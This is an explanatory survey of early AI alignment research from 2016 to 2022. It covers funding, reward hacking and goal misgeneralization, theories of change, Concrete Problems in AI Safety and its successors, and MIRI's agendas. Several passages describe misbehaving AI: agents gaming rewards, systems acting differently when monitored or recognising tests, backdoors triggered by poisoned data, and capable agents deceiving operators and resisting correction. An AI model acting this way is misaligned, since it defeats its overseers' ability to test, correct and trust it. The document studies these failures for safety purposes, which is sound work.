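# Early surveys of AI alignment research, 2016–2022: what each group was doing and why

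## Alignment research in 2016 and the need for surveys

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most people in the field worry about future systems that match or exceed human abilities, because a very capable system with the wrong goal could do enormous damage. The most serious worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

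Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes governance and more ordinary accidents. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes alignment as the technical problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable systems so that they produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Synthesis AI's *AI Safety I* (2025) collects other definitions. The researcher Jan Leike asks only that a system do the intended task as well as it could, while IBM talks about encoding human values into language models. Someone surveying the field would list different work depending on which definition they used.

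Between 2016 and 2022, researchers, laboratories and forum writers tried to map AI alignment research. They wanted to know what the open problems were, who was working on them, and why anyone should expect the work to help.

### Who was doing the research

In 2014 nearly all AI alignment research happened at two institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, did mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly studied big strategic questions about humanity's future. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Seb Farquhar, 2017) dates the field's rapid growth from its publication. Farquhar found that the combined budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential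 risk from superintelligent machines were $1.75 million in 2014, about $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016.

More than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme by then, but the technical teams were tiny. MIRI had the largest, with 7 research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, probably had the equivalent of 3 to 4 full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. Farquhar guessed 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI, then a year old, and Google Brain, another Google research team. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up at Berkeley, among the launches of 2016. Leaving CHAI aside, the named technical groups had roughly a dozen people in total.

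These numbers are rough and depend heavily on who counts as an alignment researcher. The DeepMind figure is based on anecdotal information about hiring, and Farquhar assumed a cost of $300,000 for each industry researcher. The count of a dozen also excludes academics on grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had begun to fund small technical projects, and the budget totals exclude anyone who studied verification or transparency for other reasons. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022, and a reader pointed out that its revised series already has more than 100 in 2016.

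### Training, reward and two ways to fail

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that programmers supply a machine-learning system with an objective function and a learning algorithm. The objective function scores how well the system is doing, and the learning algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve that score. Programmers do not write out the system's behaviour line by line. The usual result is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. Its designers know how well it scores, but they cannot easily tell what it has learned to do.

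Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, or "agent", takes actions in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The designer chooses a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of the environment's state, the agent's action and the state that follows. It is written R : S × A × S → ℝ, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. A reward function for a maze might return 1 when the agent reaches the exit and 0 otherwise.

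This setup can go wrong in two ways. The designer may choose an objective that fails to capture what people want, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or the objective may be fine, but the trained system may pursue something else that correlated with it during training, which is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues introduced both terms in 2019, so earlier surveys describe these problems in other words.

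*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, gives the standard example of an outer failure, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used this score as the agent's reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

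Hubinger and colleagues had only a thought experiment for inner failures. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, because both behaviors would have earned the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) then produced the effect in an actual system in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

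The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. A small change greatly reduced the failure: putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. These fixes only help a designer who already knows which two goals the training has failed to separate.

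Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment for a system that internally searches through options and ranks them by its own explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues instead use a behavioural test. An agent fails the test if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour fits the hypothesis "this agent is pursuing some goal" better than the hypothesis "this is an unoptimised device". The CoinRun agent can fail this test without doing any explicit search. Many writers still call the result an inner alignment failure, which seems fine as long as the looser meaning is clear.

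### Routes to impact

A video-game boat going in circles is harmless, so researchers need a further argument for why studying it makes advanced AI less dangerous. A route to impact is the chain of steps by which people expect a piece of research to reduce risk. Many alignment researchers call this a "theory of change", a term also common in development aid. In *Developing a Theory of Change*, a guidance note for British aid projects, UK Aid Connect asks applicants to make explicit the causal pathways, the assumptions under them, and the evidence for those assumptions.

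A project from 2022 shows what such a chain looks like. Beth Barnes, then at the Alignment Research Center, was building a dataset to test how close language models were to being able to seek power successfully. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, give the overall goal as finding out whether a model is dangerous, so that laboratories can know if it is safe to build a bigger one. Spelled out, that requires at least four things:

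1. The tests measure the dangerous ability accurately.
2. The ability grows slowly enough for a test to catch it in time.
3. Laboratories look at the result and slow down.
4. Somebody uses the delay to make the next system safer.

Any of these steps can fail. Larsen put about 70% on AI abilities jumping too fast for this kind of testing to help, which leaves about 30% for the second step, and thought that getting laboratories to slow down would be hard even in the remaining cases. The chance that the whole chain holds is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones held. If the second step has a chance of 0.3 and each of the others has 0.8, a generous figure chosen only for illustration, the product is about 0.15. Rice and Manheim also argue, without using numbers, that a theory of change is weaker the more assumptions it needs.

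I̶t is easy to over-read this sort of arithmetic, though.

A route worth 15% may be better than the alternatives, and a project can have more than one route. Larsen noted that the tests might show alignment researchers which failures are likely, even if no laboratory slowed down.

Lifland also liked the project, but for "a slightly different reason" than Barnes. Lifland hoped to learn how much current models understand about their own situation, and thought that striking examples of attempted power-seeking could persuade sceptical machine-learning researchers. This is an imputed route, meaning one supplied by the writer of a survey, rather than a stated route, which the researchers give themselves. Part of the four-step chain is strictly also imputed, since Larsen and Lifland warn that the people they describe had not endorsed the descriptions.

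Debates about research can go wrong when people confuse different arguments for it. Rice and Manheim found four different arguments for MIRI's theoretical work. Several MIRI staff members argued that the work would make researchers less confused about what agents are. Some critics seemed to be attacking the more ambitious claim that it would produce a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Refuting the second claim would not refute the first. Even supporters of a line of research may disagree about its purpose. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, lists 19 arguments for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained model computes by examining its internals.

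*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a more recent plan from Google DeepMind, makes its route explicit by setting out five assumptions. One is that AI abilities will not make large, sudden jumps given steady inputs, which is very close to the second step in the Barnes example. A reader who rejects that assumption can see which parts of the plan depend on it.

### The demand for surveys and a forerunner from 2015

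Donors needed a way to compare the several organisations asking them for money. In December 2016 a forum writer using the pseudonym Larks began a yearly literature review and charity comparison for that purpose. Farquhar's budget count served a similar need. Based on it, Farquhar suggested that the field develop more senior researchers to pursue agendas other than MIRI's, which was still the largest coherent project.

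Newcomers needed to know who was doing what. Larsen wrote most of the 2022 overview during a training programme for new alignment researchers, and the post opens with the complaint that such a source was clearly needed but no good one existed. Established computer scientists instead wanted a list of problems they could start on.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) had listed research directions, drawing on suggestions from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI. Dewey, then at Oxford, posted a version in January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published the article that December. The document became the basis for the Future of Life Institute's open letter of the same title, which more than 8,000 people signed.

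The short-term half covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. For the last of these, Russell and colleagues divide the work into four areas:

- Verification asks whether the builders built the system right, that is, whether it provably meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its requirements may still behave badly.
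- Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after it starts running.

The distinction between verification and validity is the most useful part for later work. Verification proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. The CoastRunners boat showed the same problem nearly two years later.

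The long-term half applies the same four headings to much more capable systems. Verification must cover systems that rewrite themselves, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious way of using one formal system to prove that another of similar strength is reliable. Under validity, the article expresses doubt that anyone could write down human preferences across broad domains, and suggests that systems might infer them from behaviour. Security includes "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts. Control includes the concern that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

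Russell and colleagues justify the spending with an analogy to home insurance, arguing that a modest investment makes sense as long as the chance of very capable AI is non-negligible. The analogy gives a reason to care about the problem but does little to explain how a solution to any one item would reach the people building the systems. The article presents its items as examples, not a complete list, and does not rank them or describe who was working on each, which left much for later surveys to cover.

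### The surveys from 2016 to 2022

The later surveys differ most in what they list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, its successor *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, MIRI's two agendas and a DeepMind classification all list problems. So does a talk by Paul Christiano, which breaks alignment into subproblems. A talk by Rohin Shah goes through recent lines of work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists research areas, as does a later post by Critch. An overview by Nanda sorts the field into broad kinds of approach. Evan Hubinger and Nate Soares each compared whole plans. Larks went group by group, as did Larsen and Lifland, and Shah's newsletter summarised individual papers. The first of the yearly "shallow reviews" followed in November 2023.

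| Date | Survey | Author | Form | Unit listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MIRI's first technical agenda | Soares and Fallenstein | Technical report | Problem |
| January 2015 | *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | Russell and colleagues | Article behind an open letter | Research area |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei, Olah and colleagues | Paper | Problem |
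| July 2016 | MIRI's machine-learning agenda | Taylor and colleagues | Technical report | Problem |
| December 2016 to 2021 | Yearly literature review and charity comparison | Larks | Forum posts | Group |
| From April 2018 | *Alignment Newsletter* | Shah and contributors | Newsletter | Paper |
| September 2018 | Specification, robustness and assurance | DeepMind's safety team | Blog post | Problem |
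| 2019 | *Current Work in AI Alignment* | Christiano | Talk | Problem |
| 2020 | *What's Been Happening in AI Alignment?* | Shah | Talk | Research area |
| May 2020 | *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* | Hubinger | Forum post | Plan |
| June 2020 | *ARCHES* | Critch and Krueger | Report | Research area |
| November 2020 | *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* | Critch | Forum post | Research area |
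| September 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Paper | Problem |
| December 2021 | *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* | Nanda | Forum post | Research area |
| July 2022 | *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* | Soares | Forum post | Plan |
| August 2022 | *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* | Larsen and Lifland | Forum post | Group |

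## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and its successors

Russell and colleagues had told computer scientists which areas mattered, but machine-learning researchers who agreed still had to work out what experiments to run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems and suggested experiments for each. Its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, released it that June.

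*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deals only with accidents. It defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. This excludes deliberate misuse. The paper also leaves out privacy, fairness and economic effects, though it supports work on them.

They sort accidents by what went wrong in the design:

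- The objective is wrong, so the system would do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data. Negative side effects and reward hacking belong here.
- The designer has a correct way to judge behaviour, but it costs too much to use often. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the system has too little data, or the wrong data, to act well on it. This covers safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

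A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five.

### Side effects and the impact penalty

If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it loses no reward by knocking over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage, such as sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues hope for a general solution, because very different robots should avoid much the same damage.

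The most direct idea is to penalise change to the environment. The robot then maximises

U = R − λ · d(s, b)

where R is the task reward, s is the state of the room, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ is a weight that the designer picks.

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, scoring 6, while a detour that spares the vase takes 6 steps and scores 4. Without a penalty, the robot therefore breaks the vase. Let d be the number of objects that end up different from the baseline, and let λ = 3. Suppose also that a colleague is about to put a coffee cup on a desk, and the robot can block the way by taking one extra step.

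| What the robot does | No penalty | Baseline: room at the start | Baseline: robot stands still | Baseline: known safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Goes through the vase | **6** | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Takes the detour | 4 | −2 | **1** | **4** |
| Takes the detour and blocks the colleague | 3 | **0** | −3 | 0 |

If the baseline is the room at the start, moving the cup counts as a change, so the robot does best by stopping the colleague from moving it. Amodei and colleagues warn that such an agent would resist all change, including changes that other people make. We can fix this by comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, because the cup would have moved anyway. Moving the box still counts as a change, so λ has to lie between 2 and 4. Below 2 the robot breaks the vase, and above 4 it never moves the box.

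Standing still can also do harm, since a robot that stops while carrying something heavy may drop it. The last column instead uses a policy that people already know is safe but slow, such as a 9-step route around the edge of the room. The box moves under that policy too, so its movement no longer counts against the robot, and any λ above 2 works. However, somebody has to supply the safe policy.

The choice of d also matters, because a spinning fan can count as either constant or always changing, depending on how the designer represents the room. Amodei and colleagues also suggest learning the penalty from many different tasks, or making the robot uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

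Another proposal is to penalise influence, so that the robot would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. One measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state. Amodei and colleagues argue that penalising empowerment does not work as it stands. A button that cuts power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the robot either presses it or doesn't. A bystander who writes down everything the robot does gives it maximum empowerment, even if the robot's actions have almost no real effect. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

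### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the point of the score. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more messes to clean up. The CoastRunners boat became the standard example later that year.

Amodei and colleagues argue that these cases arise from general conditions rather than careless design. The robot sees only part of the office, so its reward has to depend on imperfect perception. A stand-in measure can also stop tracking the goal when the robot optimizes for it. For example, cleaning normally uses up bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward, so a capable agent could tamper with it.

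They list ten remedies, most of which cover only some cases:

- A cap on the reward removes the payoff from extreme strategies, but does nothing about the robot with its camera off.
- Several different rewards are harder to cheat than one, unless the same trick fools them all.
- A second system can search for situations that the first one scores highly and a human would score badly. It then has to be the more powerful of the two.
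- An agent that plans ahead can receive reward for the future it predicts, so that a plan to overwrite the reward function counts against it before it acts.
- Trip wires are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. They do not prevent cheating, but they can reveal it early.

The other five include blinding the agent to how its reward arises and fixing the reward function before the agent starts to act.

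### Oversight and learning

A cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones without asking about each object. Someone who spent hours inspecting the office could judge the robot's work well, but nobody can do that for every training example. The main proposal for this problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small share of occasions but is evaluated on all of them. It has to learn easily observed proxies, such as visible dirt, and when to trust them. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it does when it sees the reward on every episode.

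"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent assigns subtasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing them. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve those of the humans overseeing it.

Safe exploration was already the best studied of the five problems. An agent must try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, and some of them, like putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, do permanent damage. Engineers often hard-code safeguards, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if they know every danger in advance. Otherwise the agent can optimise for the worst case instead of the average, learn from human demonstrations, practise in simulation, or explore only where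 a trusted policy could still recover. It could also ask a person before doing anything risky, but then it needs scalable oversight.

Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from its training, as when a robot that learned to clean factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. The main worry is that the system will be wrong but confident. Let p₀ be the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution in use, with x the input and y the correct answer. If only the mix of inputs has changed, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), a designer can reweight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose that noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech system's training data and 50% of the recordings it processes in use (invented figures). Each noisy example then gets a weight of 5.

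This fails when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples get enormous weights. A worse problem for safety is that nobody can test the assumption without knowing the correct answers in the new setting. Amodei and colleagues therefore also consider methods that only estimate how often a model is wrong. A system that cannot answer well may still detect this and then act cautiously or ask for help.

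### The case for starting with present systems

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence tended to produce speculative, imprecise arguments. They expected practical work on existing systems to be "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems" in the paper's launch post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

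Amodei gave a fuller version of the reasoning that August, in an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Amodei saw Bostrom's scenarios as roughly what happens when side effects or reward hacking occur in a system more powerful than people. Amodei described the disagreement with long-term safety researchers as tactical. Much scientific progress comes from testing an idea, seeing which part was wrong and trying again, and that requires a system to test.

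The paper was also meant to bring in mainstream researchers, and they seem to have liked it. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei said that such critics had mostly disliked the vagueness of the topic and now had something they could write papers about. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems very practical and said some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its public set of test environments. Amodei had also heard from a number of people who wanted to work on them. All of this comes from people involved in the paper, within about two months of its release. It is decent evidence of a warm reception, but little evidence of how much research followed.

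The approach in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" works only if present systems show the problems in a mild form, researchers find methods that work on them, these methods carry over to much stronger systems, and developers use them. The paper makes a good case that the mild forms exist and that methods can be tested on them. It offers mostly hope that the methods will carry over, and it says little about why developers would adopt them.

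### Do the problems stay the same?

The 2016 paper already acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and cheat somewhere less obvious. A remedy that worked on weaker systems could therefore fail on more capable ones while the problem remained.

Testing helps only if a system behaves in tests as it will in use. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues cite simple digital organisms that evolved to detect when they were being monitored, "play dead" during that time and behave differently afterwards. They warn that training a system to win human approval could similarly encourage deception.

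By July 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become a practical concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes control-undermining capabilities and behaviours as a major challenge to safety testing, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The game-playing agents of 2016 had no such ability, so experiments on them were unlikely to produce a solution.

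Some failures also don't fit well under the five headings. The 2016 discussion of distributional shift is mostly about systems that perceive or predict badly in new conditions, which was not the CoinRun agent's problem. Hendrycks and colleagues added "competent errors" to cover cases such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination.

The assumption therefore looks partly right. The problems have lasted, but researchers cannot count on methods developed on weak systems to work on strong ones.

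### The objection from real incidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with accidents and disputes involving deployed systems. The work predates 2024, since *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists it as a 2020 workshop paper.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" illustrates safe exploration with two car crashes in which a human safeguard existed but failed. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but had come to rely on it too much.

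Raji and Dobbe's main example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over subscribers' private records. They argue that companies sometimes knowingly impose harms like this on people with less power. They add that building a model can do harm before the model takes any action, for instance through energy use or badly paid data labelling.

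Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to help, and the project closed before any physician trusted it enough to use on patients. Raji and Dobbe also blame the system's failure to adapt to a new cancer drug in 2018, but the article they cite for the closure came out in 2017, so the drug cannot have been the reason.

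"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" concludes that safety research needs a socio-technical frame, which treats the machine, its users, the company and the affected public as a single system. It says designers should learn from real cases, look at everyday engineering mistakes, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

Raji and Dobbe's argument is open to some fair objections. Amodei and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to accidents, which exclude a company's knowing decision to trade away privacy. Neither car was exploring in the technical sense of trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them, so Raji and Dobbe stretch the term to cover any public test of an unfinished product. The Tesla crash also looks like a case of distributional shift, a problem they leave out, and a car that recognised the truck would have stopped even with an inattentive driver. A few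 chosen cases cannot show how often organisations are to blame. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that AI safety is itself an attempt to widen an overly narrow technical frame, though researchers sometimes do not widen it enough.

But the objection seriously weakens the 2016 argument for how this research would have an impact. Uber had an oversight tool and did not use it, and a better tool might also have gone unused. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes the system-safety case again in response to the International AI Safety Report.

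### A longer list in 2021

Two of the 2016 authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, also worked on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It keeps the format of a problem, a motivation and some research directions, but has four broad areas:

- Robustness is about withstanding attacks and rare events.
- Monitoring is about detecting misuse, anomalies and hidden abilities.
- Alignment is about giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely.
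- Systemic safety is about the setting in which people use AI, including computer security and the quality of leaders' decisions.

Hendrycks and colleagues call reward hacking "proxy gaming" and side effects "unintended consequences". They cover distributional shift under both robustness and monitoring. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings, but parts of both remain, such as helping people verify statements that would take too long to check themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the field has discarded some earlier problems, but they don't say which.

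The additions mostly come from large models trained on internet data. An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting a few poisoned examples online, so that a model trained on them misbehaves only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Models can also gain abilities that nobody planned. Larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do arithmetic without specific training in it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could easily miss this in 2016 because it assumed that designers roughly knew what their systems could do.

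Hendrycks and colleagues also rate each problem from 1 to 3 for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Proxy gaming gets 3, 2 and 2. Unintended consequences gets 2, 3 and 1, and the tractability score of 1 means they did not expect even a large research effort to achieve much at the time. They call the ratings a rough sketch.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) discusses adoption more than "Concrete Problems" does. It argues that competition pushes companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. It also argues that research can make safety cheaper and that regulators can demand more once solutions exist. These arguments answer part of Raji and Dobbe's complaint. However, the systemic research that the paper proposes is still machine learning, such as software that detects cyberattacks or forecasts political events, and the paper gives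 affected communities no larger role.

### Asking each paper for its route to impact

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) provides a 15-item questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own work, because a list of problems does not show whether a particular paper helps with any of them. The items cover the dangers the work reduces directly and the background factors it improves, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features. Hendrycks and Mazeika include the background factors because many real causes are left out when research must have a direct causal link to a prevented disaster, an argument they draw from the study of industrial accidents.

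Other items cover possible weak points: whether the results depend on strong assumptions, whether the method requires people to be reliable, and whether competition would push developers to drop it.

One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples is a well-known paper by other researchers on adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika supply their own argument for how this work could improve safety. They suggest that a powerful AI might one day optimise a learned stand-in for human values, and would find and exploit the stand-in's flaws much as an attacker would. A stand-in that is harder to fool would then be safer. They tick the competition box because the method raises training costs and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and most real image classifiers did not use it.

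Several items on the 2022 questionnaire concern whether the work also makes AI more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure the effects on both safety and general capabilities, and ideally to improve safety without adding to capabilities. This conflicts with the 2016 strategy. Amodei and colleagues had noted that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful apart from safety. That usefulness helps to attract mainstream researchers, but it counts against the work on the 2022 questionnaire.

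Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to critics that many important problems can be solved without capability gains, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models. This argument is reasonable for anomaly detection, where their data show that safety can improve separately from capabilities. It is harder to apply to oversight, because a system that learns better from scarce human feedback will usually also be a better product.

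### The five problems in 2026

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It groups research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience. Societal resilience became a separate area because efforts to prevent harm had shown gaps. The document does not use the 2016 headings, so matching them to the new priorities takes some interpretation.

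Scalable oversight looks the most urgent of the problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated it in 2016 with a robot that only needed to ask its owner fewer questions. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight.

Wrong objectives also remain a problem. The Consensus calls for better ways to specify a system's purpose and to prevent sycophancy, where a model affirms a user's harmful beliefs. Sycophancy resembles reward hacking if the model learned to please people because approval earned reward. Distributional shift still appears, as the gap between agents' reliability in benchmarks and in real use.

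Side effects and safe exploration now look more like engineering problems. Casper and Mindermann recommend two methods that don't require a formula for an agent's impact. The first is to give agents as few permissions as possible, which limits the harm they can do, much like keeping a bucket of water out of a room full of electronics. The second is sandboxing, which confines an agent to a controlled environment so that its mistakes don't affect anything outside it.

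Many of the other priorities concern misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual abuse images. Amodei and colleagues had excluded misuse by definition. Adoption also remains a problem. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

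## MIRI's two technical agendas

While Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could test on the systems of 2016, MIRI started with what people would have to understand before they could trust a system smarter than themselves. By mid-2016 it had two lists of problems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out a theoretical programme that made few assumptions about how anyone would build such a system. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, July 2016) added a list for systems built with machine learning.

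According to the launch post, *New paper*, MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas. MIRI also changed the older agenda's title from "Aligning superintelligence with human interests" to its present one to make the difference between the agendas clearer.

### The agent foundations agenda

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They don't expect this to happen by default. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable agent has reasons to take resources from people, deceive its operators and resist correction. They see three challenges:

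- Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) means building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it.
- Value specification means stating beneficial goals formally, or building a system that can learn them.
- Error tolerance means getting the agent to cooperate while programmers fix the mistakes that early versions will inevitably contain.

Most of the agenda is about HRAD, because that challenge produced the most questions that researchers could start on immediately.

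Soares and Fallenstein used four tests to choose problems. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which already had plenty of researchers. It had to be about alignment rather than making AI more capable in general. It also had to be unsafe to delegate to AI. An AI with poor vision could still improve computer vision, but nobody should ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons.

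The focus test is the hardest for HRAD to pass. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that decision theory and reasoning under uncertainty sound like general AI research, and that progress on them might help people build more capable systems. They reply that developers could reach superintelligence with methods nobody understands, but could not justify trusting the result.

MIRI explains the need for theory with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw a tree of every possible move and reply, then work backwards from the ends of the games to find the best first move. The full tree is far too big to build, but it defines what a good move is. That definition lets a programmer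 explain why a practical shortcut, such as looking only a few moves ahead, should work.

MIRI wanted an equivalent of Shannon's tree for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand both exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why a particular practical system solves it. Theorists could start on the first question in 2014, but the second has to wait until somebody has a design for such a system. Soares and Fallenstein concede that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, but argue that this order is too dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic.

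MIRI's researchers also did not think extensive testing could replace theory. In one experiment, a program searching for a circuit that would oscillate found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed that solution.

### The four HRAD topics

**Realistic world-models.** Solomonoff induction, proposed in 1964, is an idealised way to predict observations. The learner considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and rules out those that conflict with its observations. This learner is outside its environment, but a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to model. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a version of the theory for learners that are part of their environment.

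A related problem, which MIRI calls ontology identification, concerns the agent's goals. Suppose its goal is to make diamond, defined by an arrangement of atoms. If it then replaces its atomic model of physics with a quantum one, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new model.

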